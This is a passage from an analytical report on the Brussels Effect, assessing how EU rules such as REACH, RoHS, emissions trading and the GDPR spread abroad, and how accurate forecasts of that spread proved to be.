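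South Korea is the strongest case of diffusion. *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance* (Pasquier, 2022) draws on work by the political scientist Katja Biedenkopf, who found REACH's concepts and language in many parts of the Korean act. Trade was a motive, because Korean manufacturers sell electronics and other goods whose supply chains end in Europe. They had also already dealt with EU rules on hazardous materials in electronics. But Biedenkopf found that Korean officials were also learning from a policy they admired, and the country had begun to tighten its environmental law before REACH existed.

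The Korean law at first copied REACH only in part, because it required registration of older substances only if they were on a government list. Since 2019 it has covered every older substance sold at one tonne or more. For new substances it was stricter than REACH, with a threshold of 0.1 tonnes, until an amendment raised this to one tonne from January 2025. That change weakened the Korean law and brought it closer to REACH.

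Turkey had less choice than South Korea. As a candidate for EU membership in a customs union with the EU, it was generally expected to align its law with the EU's, and its 2017 regulation follows REACH in most details, including the forums in which companies share test data. Tracy and Denison report another motive from 2011, when Turkish officials feared that companies would send Turkey the chemicals that Europe had restricted. The regulation came four years later than planned, and the data will come later still. Companies originally had to register by the end of 2023, but the government replaced that deadline with three others, the last of them in 2030. On rung 4, Turkey has a law in force, but its main obligation is mostly not yet due.

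Something similar happened on a larger scale in the Eurasian Economic Union, the Russian-led trade bloc. It adopted a registration system modelled on Europe's in March 2017, but by 2022 Pasquier thought the system might not start in 2023 as announced.

Pasquier also credits Taiwan with a universal registration requirement since 2019. This is loosely true, because companies must report nearly every substance they make or import in amounts above 100 kg a year. But Taiwan requires full hazard data on only 106 of the older substances, and the lack of knowledge about older substances was the problem REACH was meant to solve.

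China's 2010 order is widely known in the trade as "China REACH", which is misleading because the order, like its 2021 replacement, covered only new substances. China still had no universal registration of existing substances when Pasquier wrote. For new substances, however, China's rules were stricter than the EU's in some respects. Heyen (2012) notes in *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate* that the 2010 rules required a minimum set of data for new chemicals at any volume and a risk assessment above one tonne, whereas REACH requires a safety report only above ten tonnes. A score based only on strictness would rank China above some of the countries that copied REACH.

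Japan shares REACH's one-tonne threshold, but companies there report the volumes and uses of a substance each year, and the government decides which substances to assess. Tracy and Denison found Japan's near-ban on the worst chemicals, which requires permission for any remaining use, "quite similar" to authorisation under REACH. The two are similar, but Japan had controlled PCB-type chemicals this way since 1973, so it is unclear which influenced the other. The direction of influence is even less clear for Canada, which decided in 1999 to sort through the roughly 23,000 chemicals in commerce there. Pasquier nevertheless treats the later Canadian and Japanese reforms as responses to REACH.

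Jones and Burns (2024), in *REACHing for divergence*, similarly distinguish countries that closely copied REACH, such as South Korea, Turkey and Switzerland, from those that adopted certain aspects of it, such as China, Japan and India. India's inclusion is doubtful, because the rules they cite were a draft in 2020 and were still a draft in 2025.

Several of these reforms had another common source. Governments had agreed at a 2002 summit in Johannesburg to minimise the harm from chemicals by 2020, and the United Nations had produced the Globally Harmonized System, a standard scheme for classifying and labelling hazards. Banerjee described Taiwan's 2009 draft as intended to comply with that scheme, and China's reforms as supporting it. She saw both as processes run by the authorities, which is close to the opposite of REACH. Pasquier relies partly on the fact that so many laws followed soon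 after 2006, but this timing is weak evidence because governments were also working towards the same UN target.

### The British copy

The United Kingdom could adopt REACH more easily than any other country, because it already had the law. When it left the EU's single market at the start of 2021, it kept the text of REACH for Great Britain, while Northern Ireland continued to follow the EU version. But it lost access to the full registration dossiers, so British companies had to register again, often paying other firms for the right to use data they had already relied on in Europe. In 2022 the government estimated the cost at £1.5 billion to £3.5 billion.

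The first deadline for full data was October 2023. The government moved it to October 2026, with later deadlines in 2028 and 2030, and in 2025 proposed moving the first to 2029. The British regulator's limited capacity is part of the trouble. Jones and Burns report that it has 40 staff and an expected annual budget of £13 million, compared with 400 staff and €100 million at the European agency. They also find that Britain has considered far fewer restrictions since leaving the EU.

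Britain helped to write REACH, so this is not diffusion in the usual sense. Even so, copying the text almost exactly did not reproduce the original system, which depends on thousands of dossiers and on people qualified to read them. Countries that copied REACH from outside the EU had to build up both from a lower base, which probably explains many of the long deadlines in the table.

### Why American companies did not ask for REACH

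The forecasts for the United States depended on what its chemical companies would do. From 2001 to 2006, the industry and the Bush administration lobbied in Brussels against REACH. *Europe's Reach*, written during that campaign, reports that pressure from industry and prominent non-EU countries forced concessions on the law's scope. After REACH took effect, Sachs called the industry's stance "the major wildcard" for reform in the United States.

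After Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, European chemical companies began to support a similar law for the whole European Community, partly to avoid trade barriers. Sachs thought the reverse might now happen, with American exporters pressing for compulsory testing at home. This is the lobbying route in Bradford's theory, and the chemical industry seemed likely to follow it because it was highly globalised and had a large market in Europe.

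Heyen looked for evidence of this in congressional testimony, trade associations' position papers and correspondence with a policy director at Dow, and found none. By 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the main trade association, accepted that TSCA needed modernising, but it told Congress "emphatically", in Sachs's word, that it was not advocating REACH. The head of the soap and detergent makers' association said, "don't do what Europe did". Heyen concluded that REACH had some influence on the American debate but that the business case for copying it was not strong enough.

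Some figures in Heyen's notes suggest why. About 6% of American chemical output went to the EU, and REACH covered around half of that, so it directly affected only about 3% of output. A similar American law would have required data on much of the other 97%. An exporter can also sell the same molecule in both markets and file a registration dossier only in the EU, so the cost of maintaining two versions (D in the comparison of a company's choices) is close to zero. The 3% estimate is rough because companies keep the share of their products covered by REACH confidential. Heyen's evidence also stops in 2012.

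Later events complicate this account but do not refute it. Botos (2015), in *Industrial Chemical Regulation in the European Union and the United States*, discloses that the American Chemistry Council, Dow and DuPont helped pay for a 2011 study, which she co-wrote, of what the United States could learn from REACH. Dow announced that it would base its management of chemical risks worldwide on its REACH work, which is de facto diffusion, at least as stated policy. According to Pasquier, around 2015 a panel of experts convened with industry support favoured a "no data, no market" system. Environmentalists opposed it because they did not trust companies to assess their own chemicals, and Senator Barbara Boxer compared a related proposal to a fox guarding a hen-house. Their opposition does not fit the California Effect, which assumes that environmentalists want the strict foreign rule.

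American states were more willing to follow Europe. By the end of 2007, 11 of them had restricted brominated flame retardants, after an EU ban in 2003. In 2008 California passed a law on safer alternatives, which Sachs attributes partly to REACH. He suggested that a patchwork of state laws might push Congress to act, and that forecast holds up well. The desire for a single national standard became one of the industry's main reasons for supporting reform, and the eventual federal law limits states' power to regulate a chemical during and after a federal assessment.

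In December 2015, with bipartisan bills before both houses of Congress, Botos wrote that it was clear the United States would not implement a REACH-like system. Her forecast proved correct when President Obama signed the reform in June 2016. The amended TSCA requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide on each new chemical before it goes on sale and to work through existing chemicals in order of priority, and it gives the agency stronger powers to order tests. But it contains no general duty to supply data, and the government must still show that an existing chemical is dangerous. By the end of 2024, the EPA had completed restrictions on five chemicals under the new evaluation process.

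The United States adopted none of REACH's distinctive features in its 2016 reform, so Pasquier is too generous in counting the reform among the successes of EU strategy, if success means adopting the rule. There is some evidence that REACH led Congress to act sooner, since almost all of Botos's interviewees thought the momentum for reform would have been weaker without it. Sachs's forecast held up well, mainly because he had said that adoption of "every component" was unlikely. But his claim that REACH was about to reshape American law, read alone, would have led readers to expect much more change than occurred.

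### Electronics: the rule that was easy to copy

The EU's directive restricting hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment, known as RoHS, went much more smoothly. The EU adopted it in January 2003 and applied it from July 2006. It set maximum concentrations for six substances: lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two families of flame retardants. The usual limit is 0.1% by weight of each material in the product, or 0.01% for cadmium. The EU has since added four plastic softeners.

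Other governments began adopting similar rules before the directive applied. A 2003 California law banned the sale of certain devices with screens if the EU directive would keep them off the European market. China issued its own rules in 2006 and South Korea in 2007. India, Turkey, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and the Eurasian Economic Union followed. These rules vary in strictness. China at first required mainly labels and information, and only began applying the limits to a list of products in 2019, while Japan relied on labelling.

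Bradford's conditions fit RoHS better than REACH. A manufacturer that solders circuit boards with lead for one market and without it for another needs separate production lines, separate stocks of components and a way to prevent mix-ups. Removing the lead everywhere is often cheaper. A government that copies the rule then imposes little on its exporters, who already comply. It also needs no counterpart to the European Chemicals Agency, because the rule is a short list of substances and limits, and a laboratory can test finished products against it.

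### A carbon market across the OECD by 2015

The EU adopted its emissions trading scheme in October 2003 and started it in 2005. The scheme caps total emissions from power stations and factories, and companies must hold a tradable allowance for each tonne they emit. In January 2009, in a paper on its aims for the Copenhagen climate summit, the European Commission said the EU should seek to build a carbon market across the OECD by 2015 by linking its scheme to comparable ones elsewhere. It said the EU should then extend the market to the more advanced developing countries by 2020.

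"Should seek" makes this a goal rather than a forecast, but the date had some basis at the time. Barack Obama had just taken office promising a national emissions trading scheme. That June the House of Representatives passed a bill to create one, by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

In January 2009 the OECD had 30 members, 11 of them outside the EU. At the end of 2015, five of those 11 (Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, New Zealand and South Korea) had a nationwide emissions trading scheme. Only Iceland and Norway shared a market with the EU, and they had joined its scheme in 2008 through the European Economic Area, so the 2009 goal had produced no new links by its deadline.

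The Commission came closest with Australia, which agreed in August 2012 to connect its scheme to the EU's in stages from July 2015. Australian voters then elected a government that had promised to abolish the carbon price, and it did so in July 2014, a year before the first stage. Switzerland signed an agreement in 2017 and linked its scheme to the EU's in January 2020. Britain left the EU scheme after Brexit and set up its own in 2021, and in May 2025 the two sides agreed to work towards linking them.

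Emissions trading has spread widely. The International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum of governments, counted 38 systems in force in early 2025, including subnational ones. China opened a national scheme in 2021 that covers more emissions than Europe's, and Japan legislated for a compulsory one from 2026. A forecaster would therefore have been right to expect other countries to adopt emissions trading, but almost entirely wrong to expect them to join a common market with Europe. Linking schemes is the counterpart of rung 3, and it is demanding for the same reason as an adequacy decision. Each government has to accept the other's allowances as valid, which means giving up some control over its own carbon price. China's scheme has tied allowances to output instead of fixing a total, which would make it hard to link to a European cap.

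The wide spread of carbon rules is also uncertain evidence of a Brussels Effect. Sachs lists tradable emissions permits among the ideas that Europe imported from the United States, which had used them against acid rain in the 1990s. The EU has put more direct pressure on other countries since January 2026, when it began charging for the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods. The charge falls if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home. In 2025, Turkey passed a climate law that provides for an emissions trading scheme, in anticipation of the charge.

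### The airlines

The EU tried once to extend its carbon scheme to foreign companies directly. A 2008 directive extended the scheme, from January 2012, to every flight that landed at or left a European airport, whatever the airline's nationality. An airline flying from San Francisco to London would have needed allowances for the whole journey, including the part over America. The directive's preamble suggested that the scheme could serve as a model for the rest of the world.

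By Bradford's conditions, the EU's carbon rule for airlines seemed likely to spread. The market was large, the rule was strict, and airlines could not avoid it while still flying to Europe. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a challenge by American airlines in December 2011. But China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and India also objected. In November 2012 the Commission backed down, proposing to suspend the rule for flights to and from other continents while the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, worked on a global measure. Two weeks later, Obama signed a law that allowed his government to shield American carriers from the scheme.

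The suspension was meant to last a year, but the EU has extended it several times, and its 2023 revision of the scheme kept most long-haul flights out until the end of 2026. The UN body agreed in 2016 on a measure under which airlines buy offsets for emissions above a baseline. European pressure probably hastened that agreement, so the episode was not a complete failure, but offsetting growth in emissions is much weaker than capping them. Bradford predicted that the stricter regulator prevails even against another great power. This case shows that the prediction holds only if the regulator is willing to enforce the rule when foreign governments, and not just foreign companies, refuse to comply.

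### Genetically modified crops

European policy on genetically modified (GM) crops shows that a rule can fail to spread widely abroad even with a large market behind it. From the late 1990s EU governments blocked new approvals, and in 2003 the EU replaced that informal moratorium with a strict system. Companies need authorisation for each GM crop, must trace it through the supply chain, and must label food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM. Farmers in the EU grow hardly any GM crops apart from one variety of maize, mostly in Spain.

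The area under GM crops grew from about 68 million hectares in 2003 to 190 million in 2019, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the technology. It should have stopped growing or shrunk if the strict approach had spread. Brazil, a major supplier of soya to Europe, legalised GM soya in the same years that the European system took effect. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization and largely won in 2006. Some countries did follow Europe. Zambia refused GM food aid during a food shortage in 2002, partly from fear of losing European customers, and several other African governments kept GM crops out for years.

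The pull was weak partly because most of the GM soya that Europe imports goes into animal feed, and EU law requires no label on meat, milk or eggs from animals fed on it. A Brazilian farmer could therefore plant an EU-approved GM variety and still sell to Europe. Farmers were under pressure to avoid varieties the EU had not yet approved, which is a much smaller change than giving up GM crops.

Labelling rules spread much further than restrictions on growing GM crops. Dozens of countries now require some form of labelling for GM food, including China, Brazil and, under a 2016 law, the United States. The US rule applies above a 5% threshold, counts only ingredients in which modified genetic material is detectable, and lets companies provide the information through a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

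## 2016 to 2022: forecasts that the GDPR would become the world standard

More than 100 countries already had privacy laws when the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, whereas almost no other country had a law comparable to REACH when the EU adopted it. Forecasts that the GDPR would spread were therefore largely forecasts that those countries would rewrite their laws to match it. The GDPR kept most of the 1995 Directive's principles, but added rights such as data portability (taking one's data from one service to another) and let regulators fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

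### What officials and Bradford expected

In December 2015, Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU institutions handle personal data, said in a speech that several countries were waiting for the GDPR before adopting or revising their own laws (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2015). In spring 2016, he forecast in *The EU GDPR as a clarion call for a new global digital gold standard* that the regulation "is going to raise the bar for data protection laws around the world". He also hoped for a common worldwide standard within a generation, the period for which the GDPR was likely to apply, so it is too early to score that part.

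Jan Philipp Albrecht, the European Parliament's negotiator on the GDPR, predicted in *How the GDPR Will Change the World* (2016) that other governments "will be under pressure to raise their data protection standards" to give their economies access to the EU's digital market. He also expected the GDPR to serve as a "global gold standard". He named Japan as a country already discussing similar rules, and Japan received its EU adequacy decision in 2019.

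By May 2018, when the law began to apply, officials had moved from saying that it would set a global standard to saying that it already did. Albrecht said that the EU "sets a global standard" in a statement from his parliamentary group, Greens/EFA. Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, and her colleague Andrus Ansip were a little more careful, saying in a joint statement that the new rules were "beginning to set a global standard for privacy" (Ansip and Jourová, 2018). One specialist who worked in Brussels until August 2016 recalled in *The GDPR at Two* that "we never imagined" the law would set off waves of reform across the world.

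Bradford's book *The Brussels Effect* came out in early 2020 and used data protection as one of its main examples. Bradford expected the EU to keep its influence over other countries' rules for some time, even as China's economy grew and the EU's share of the world economy shrank.

None of these people said how many countries would follow or by when, but Jourová did give criteria for judging whether a country had followed. In a 2019 speech reported by the IAPP, she said that countries all over the world were applying rules with similar features: an overarching privacy law, a core set of safeguards and rights, and an independent supervisory authority. Many laws have the first two features but lack an independent authority.

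### Gartner's two numbers

Gartner, an American research and advisory company, made the forecasts that are easiest to check. In September 2020 it predicted that "modern privacy regulations" would cover the personal data of 65% of the world's population by 2023, up from 10% in 2020 (Gartner, 2020). In May 2022 it predicted that coverage would reach 75% by the end of 2024 (Gartner, 2022).

In the 2024 update of its directory, the IAPP said that the spread of privacy laws had "surpassed" Gartner's prediction. It calculated that the 137 countries with a national privacy law held 6.3 billion people, or 79.3% of the world's population. For a later edition, Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports such laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, covering about 80% of the world's people.

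However, the IAPP counted any national privacy law, whereas Gartner had specified "modern" ones. Gartner's press releases did not define the word, and the headline of the second omitted it, but it seems to have meant laws similar to the GDPR. Nader Henein, the analyst behind both forecasts, said in 2020 that lawmakers were introducing laws "that seek parity with the GDPR" and would bring their countries closer to an adequacy decision. The forecasts' 10% starting point also suggests a narrow definition. By the IAPP's own count, 120 countries had a national privacy law in 2017, and they held far more than a tenth of the world's population. On the UN's population estimates, the EU, its partners in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and the countries with adequacy decisions together held just under 10% in 2020. Gartner's definition must have covered roughly these countries, at least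 for the baseline.

The result depends mainly on China and India. In early 2024 China had about 17.5% of the world's population and India about 17.8%, which leaves 64.7% for everyone else. Without both of them, Gartner could not have reached 65% even if every other country on Earth had passed a modern law. With only China, it needed about 73% of everyone else:

(65 − 17.5) / 64.7 ≈ 0.73

With both, it needed just 46% of everyone else.

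China's law took effect in November 2021. India's parliament passed its law in August 2023, but the government did not issue the rules to bring it into force until late 2025, after both of Gartner's deadlines. Subtracting India's 17.8% from the IAPP's 79.3% leaves 61.5%, which is an upper limit for laws in force because some other laws on the list had not taken effect either.

Whether China's law resembles the GDPR is a matter of judgment. A map of GDPR-style laws by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, describes the Chinese law as similar but less detailed, and as intended partly to protect national security. The law fails Jourová's test because its supervisor, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is not independent of the government.

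| What counts as covered | Share of world population, early 2024 | 65% by 2023 | 75% by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any national law, passed | 79.3% | Right | Right |
| Any national law, in force | At most 61.5% | Wrong | Wrong |
| GDPR-like law, passed, counting both China and India | Below 79.3% | Probably right | Doubtful |
| GDPR-like law, passed, counting India but not China | Below 61.8% | Wrong | Wrong |
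| GDPR-like law, in force, counting China | Below 61.5% | Wrong | Wrong |
| The GDPR itself or a full adequacy decision | About 10% | Wrong | Wrong |

The 75% forecast is doubtful even on the generous third row, where it passes by only 4.3 percentage points, or about 350 million people. Excluding Russia and Mexico would remove most of that margin. CEPA finds that Russia's law lacks several of the GDPR's main limits on the use of data, and that Mexico's lacks independent oversight. Counting American state laws would not make the failed forecasts correct, because the states' populations are too small. California, for instance, has about 0.5% of the world's population.

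If "by 2023" meant the start of that year, the 65% forecast was wrong on every row, because India had not yet passed its law.

The IAPP therefore judged Gartner's forecasts too generously. The 65% forecast was roughly right if passing a law is enough and China's law counts as modern, but the 75% forecast is hard to defend unless any privacy law counts as modern. Gartner was right that privacy laws would spread widely. Between 2020 and 2023, China, Indonesia, Nigeria and India all passed general privacy laws that drew on the GDPR, and Brazil's and Thailand's took effect. A 2020 forecast of little change would have been much less accurate. But on the strictest row, which is also the closest to Gartner's own starting point, the share was about 10% both in 2020 and at the end of 2024.

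### What other countries took from the GDPR

Graham Greenleaf, whose counts of privacy laws supplied the evidence for earlier forecasts, has also estimated how many of those laws the GDPR influenced. In 2023 he told Swift, in *The GDPR at five*, that 42 countries had passed laws since 2017, almost all of them outside Europe and strongly influenced by the GDPR. Adding countries that had passed or revised laws shortly before, in anticipation of the GDPR, gave "up to 67 countries outside Europe showing significant GDPR influence". That was around half of the roughly 135 countries outside the EU that then had a privacy law. Greenleaf added that "which bits of the GDPR are emulated varies a great deal".

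CEPA's map shows some of that variation. Rules on consent and rights to see and correct one's data appear almost everywhere. New Zealand's law has no right to data portability, which Albrecht had singled out as an innovation, and South Korea's and Rwanda's laws have weaker versions than the EU's. New Zealand and South Korea both have adequacy decisions, so the European Commission evidently doesn't regard portability as essential. Vietnam's 2023 decree borrowed heavily from the GDPR but put a police cybercrime department in charge. India's act contains large exemptions for the government.

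Adequacy decisions have come much more slowly than new laws. Since Gartner's first forecast, the Commission has granted adequacy to the United Kingdom, South Korea, the United States (for companies that join a special framework) and Brazil. The United Kingdom was still using the EU's own text at the time. Henein was right that many of the new laws would move countries "one step closer" to adequacy, but few of those countries have received a decision.

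Enforcement is weaker still. Indonesia passed its law in 2022 and was supposed to have a supervisory authority by 2024, but CEPA found that it still had none in mid-2025. Egypt passed its law in 2020 but had no working regulator. Zambia's law lacks an independent regulator and effective fines. By contrast, EU regulators had issued 2,057 GDPR fines worth €3.8 billion by May 2023, according to Swift. One €1.2 billion fine against Meta made up almost a third of that total. Spain's regulator issued the most fines, 748, but they came to only €56 million, so the European average is misleading.

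*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) offers the best comparison of enforcement. It rated enforcement against web tracking without consent as high in Germany and Spain, medium in Australia, Canada, South Korea and California, and low in Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa. Brazil's regulator had mostly punished data breaches, and most of its early cases involved public bodies. South Korea's law requires consent in advance, as the GDPR does, but practice there is very different. Of the popular South Korean sites that Yu and colleagues visited, 75.9% connected to at least one tracking company and only 1.8% showed a cookie banner.

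When countries copied the GDPR, its influence was rarely the only reason they passed a law. Brazil's law, passed in 2018 soon after the GDPR took effect, closely resembles it. Rafael Zanatta, who directs a Brazilian privacy think tank, told Swift that the bill might still be waiting without the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The outgoing president also supported the bill, and lawmakers doubted that his successor would. Zanatta also credits Brazil's loss to Belgium in the World Cup quarter-final, because a win would have led to a national holiday and disrupted the vote. He also described decades of contact between legal scholars in Brazil, Portugal and Spain. The GDPR gave Brazil a text to work from and a reason to act, but a forecaster could not have predicted the year of the law from that alone.

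### The United States

The United States was the biggest exception to the supposed world standard, and European officials were more hopeful than confident that this would change. In DW's 2018 interview *End of the digital Wild West*, the interviewer pointed out that American lawmakers had blocked similar safeguards and asked whether the EU was really setting a global standard. Jourová replied that she hoped Europe would "set a good example". China Daily's *EU urges Washington to adopt its privacy laws* reports that in April 2019 she welcomed steps towards an American federal law.

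Congress has not passed a general privacy law. It came closest in July 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill defined personal data broadly, as the GDPR does. The full House never voted on it, and a successor stalled in 2024. Lawmakers disagreed mainly about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue, and the EU could do little about either dispute.

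Albrecht expected governments to raise their standards to secure access to European data, but the United States secured that access with a special framework for companies. The lobbying that Bradford's theory predicts was weak there. Mark Zuckerberg and Tim Cook called for strict privacy rules like Europe's, but other technology groups wanted laxer ones, and the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, condemned the GDPR as a likely barrier to trade.

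California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and 19 US states had broad consumer privacy laws by the end of 2024. Swift found the GDPR's terms "data controller" and "data processor" in at least nine of the state laws that existed in 2023. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who led the campaign for California's stricter 2020 law, has often said that he modelled it on the GDPR.

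The state laws nevertheless differ from the GDPR on a central point. EU law requires a website to get users' consent before tracking them for advertising, while California's law lets it track them until they object. California and several other states do require companies to obey an automatic "do not sell" signal from the user's browser, and in 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million for failing to handle such requests properly.

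Gunst and De Ville (2021), in *How the GDPR Conquered Silicon Valley*, investigated whether the Brussels Effect caused California's 2018 privacy law. They used process tracing, which means working out what evidence each step in a causal chain should have left and then looking for it. If Bradford's account was right, large companies should first have applied the GDPR to Americans and then lobbied to align California's rules with it, and the state government should have made similar arguments. The study therefore examined the privacy policies of Apple, Facebook and Google, the lobbying over how California would implement the law, and the government's reasoning while drafting the law and its regulations.

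It concluded that the Brussels Effect had played a role, which was larger for some provisions than for others. This is some of the best evidence for the lobbying route, which has few other clear cases, although much of the lobbying was about how to apply a law that California had already passed. California also had strong reasons of its own to pass the law. Mactaggart had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the 2018 ballot, and legislators passed the act quickly so that he would withdraw the measure.

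American law has also influenced European law. California began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2003, long before the GDPR made this a general duty in Europe. State legislators who require breach notices therefore did not necessarily get the idea from the EU.

### Whether companies applied the GDPR outside Europe

Many writers assumed that companies would extend the GDPR to everyone because running two systems costs more than running one. Frankenreiter complained in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that evidence for such cost-driven effects was scarce. There is now a fair amount of evidence, and its findings depend on whether researchers looked at what companies wrote, how they answered customers or what their websites did.

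Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, tested how companies answered access requests, in which a person asks for a copy of the data a company holds about them. Canadians already had a right to this, and their federal law did not change in any relevant way when the GDPR arrived. A change in Canadian law therefore could not explain any improvement in how companies from outside Europe treated Canadians.

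In April and May 2018, nine participants in Canada and eight in the EU sent 80 requests to airlines and social media companies. The analysis covered 76 requests to 35 companies. About two thirds got a reply, and 27 (36%) got one that the researchers judged helpful on a fairly lenient scale. Of the 20 companies that received requests from both places, 12 gave the same or nearly the same response to both. Of the other eight, four were more helpful to the European requester and four to the Canadian. The differences seemed to depend on which employee handled the request.

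Mahieu and colleagues then compared the results with two studies from 2013, using a statistical model that adjusted for the industry, the company's location and the persistence of the person asking. They estimated an 82% probability that responses to requests not covered by EU law had improved. Their best estimate was that the odds of a helpful response to these requests had risen by a factor of 2.37, almost as much as for requests that EU law did cover (2.50). A factor of 2.37 would, for example, raise a 27% chance of a helpful response to 47%.

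The numbers behind this are small. The 2013 Canadian study contained only 11 requests, all to social media companies, and one got a helpful response, compared with five of 21 in 2018. The model also cannot separate the effect of the GDPR from that of other events between 2013 and 2018, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke a month before the participants sent their letters. Mahieu and colleagues reply that a general trend is unlikely because it would also have to explain the equally large improvement inside Europe, but a worldwide scandal could have caused both improvements.

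Their evidence on privacy policies is stronger. Almost all the companies rewrote their policies in April or May 2018, and most showed Canadians and Europeans the same text. The number of policies that mentioned a right to complain to a regulator rose from nine of 33 before the GDPR to 34 of 35 afterwards. The timing is hard to explain without the GDPR. Yet some companies limited the new rights to Europeans. WeChat's section on users' rights, for instance, applied only to residents of the EU.

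Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found in *Filling the Void* that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same privacy policy on their American and European sites. Firms with a physical presence in the EU were more likely to extend European terms to Americans.

The two studies differ on why companies did this. Mahieu and colleagues credit the expectation of strict enforcement, because the right of access was much the same under the old Directive and the main change was the size of the fines. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the idea that firms put GDPR terms in their American policies for fear that a regulator might apply those policies to Europeans. They suggest that networks of compliance staff may carry the practice across borders. Both explanations could be right, since large fines could lead a company to hire privacy specialists for Europe, who then write one policy for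 everybody.

The evidence on what websites do is mixed. Batikas and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that the sites reduced their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect. Sites aimed at audiences outside the EU did so too, which looks like a Brussels Effect.

In January 2025, Yu and colleagues set up identical computers in ten countries, visited the same 525 globally popular websites from each, and recorded for 60 seconds which advertising, analytics and social media trackers each site contacted. Among the 420 sites that loaded in every country, the average site contacted 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany and Spain, 9.7 from the other eight countries, and 11.7 from California.

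Cookie banners showed the same division:

| Where the site showed a banner | Number of sites (of 420) |
|---|---|
| All ten countries | 119 |
| Exactly two countries | 72, of which 68 chose Germany and Spain |
| Exactly three countries | 40 |
| No country | 97 |

The 119 sites in the top row are 28% of the total, which Yu and colleagues call a "moderate Brussels effect". Germans saw a banner on about 310 sites, and around 38% of those showed one to everybody. Even this share overstates how far protection spread, because a banner only informs people or asks for their consent, and all ten countries require some kind of notice anyway. Yu and colleagues conclude that, for most of the world, EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe and leaves others much as they were. They cannot prove that the law caused the difference, but they compared the same sites and changed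 only the visitor's location.

The cost of keeping two versions (D in the comparison of a company's choices) explains the pattern well. A separate privacy policy for each country takes extra legal work, while showing everyone the same one costs almost nothing. A company that has built a tool for downloading personal data can also open it to Canadians cheaply. Tracking is different because each person tracked brings in advertising money, and a website can easily tell where a visitor is. Companies can now buy ready-made software for treating visitors differently by location. Nearly a quarter of the visits in the study triggered a request to a location-checking address run by OneTrust, which sells consent software.

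Some companies went further. *The New York Times* stopped targeting advertisements at European readers based on their behaviour but kept doing so elsewhere. Several American news sites blocked visitors from the EU. Albrecht had written that no company handling data would be able to ignore the new standard. He was right in the sense that these publishers responded to it, but they did not apply it to their American readers.

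### Costs in poorer countries and second thoughts in Brussels

Critics object that the GDPR's spread has harmed many of the countries that copied it. The most forceful is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Its paper *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls the process "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries adopt expensive rules they had no part in writing and lack the staff and money to administer them. It also argues that local firms spend money on compliance that they might have spent on new products, while large Western companies can absorb the cost more easily.

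ITIF's best point is that those countries may get little in return. It cites a study that found up to 14% more digital trade among countries with adequacy decisions, but when ITIF wrote, Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South that had one. Brazil has since become the third. Kenya passed a GDPR-style law in 2019 with the EU's active support and still has no decision. If the benefits go mainly to countries the Commission has approved, Kenya has taken on much of the burden of such a law without most of the benefits.

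ITIF's figures on economic damage are much weaker. It cites estimates that tighter restrictions on data cut economic output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. GDPR-style laws can hardly have caused any such losses, because the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, South Africa's law did not become fully enforceable until 2021, and Indonesia passed its law in 2022. ITIF also blames the GDPR for requirements to store data inside a country's borders. The GDPR restricts transfers abroad but has no general requirement to store data locally, and governments such as Russia's and China's had their own reasons for imposing one.

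Defenders of the GDPR reply that countries chose these laws because their citizens wanted protection. CEPA says that many governments share Europe's concerns but also want to keep data flowing. Brazil fits this reply well because its lawmakers were responding to a scandal and a domestic campaign, and the country later made data protection a constitutional right. Kenya fits it less well, since CEPA thinks the wish to take part in the EU market probably inspired the law there. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, supported both sides in a 2022 speech that ITIF quotes. He said that European standards, inspired by European values, tend to become global, but also that the EU's strength lies in its economic power and its capacity to use it.

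If a regulator has no staff to enforce the law, the law probably costs companies less than ITIF fears, but it also protects people less than its defenders hope. The burden may then fall mostly on the firms that obey.

On the GDPR's fifth anniversary, Jourová and Reynders (2023) said in a joint statement that "we set global standards for the safe regulation of data flows". In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would narrow what counts as personal data in some situations, make it easier to train AI systems on such data, and require companies to report a breach to regulators only if it is likely to put people at high risk. It would also tighten the law by making websites obey automatic privacy signals from a user's browser, much as California already does. The proposal was still under negotiation in 2026,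 according to PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first*.

If it passes, some countries that copied the 2016 text will have stricter rules on these points than the EU. They will then have to decide whether to follow the EU again.

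## 2018 to 2026: forecasts of which countries would pass privacy laws, and when

Each year since 2017, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has asked privacy lawyers and compliance officers what they expect from their own country's legislature in the coming months. The forecasts it publishes often say which country will follow the GDPR next and in what year, which officials who called the GDPR a world standard rarely did. The forecasters know the bills and the politicians involved, and many of the bills were modelled on the GDPR, so their record gives a fair idea of how predictable the next step in its spread was.

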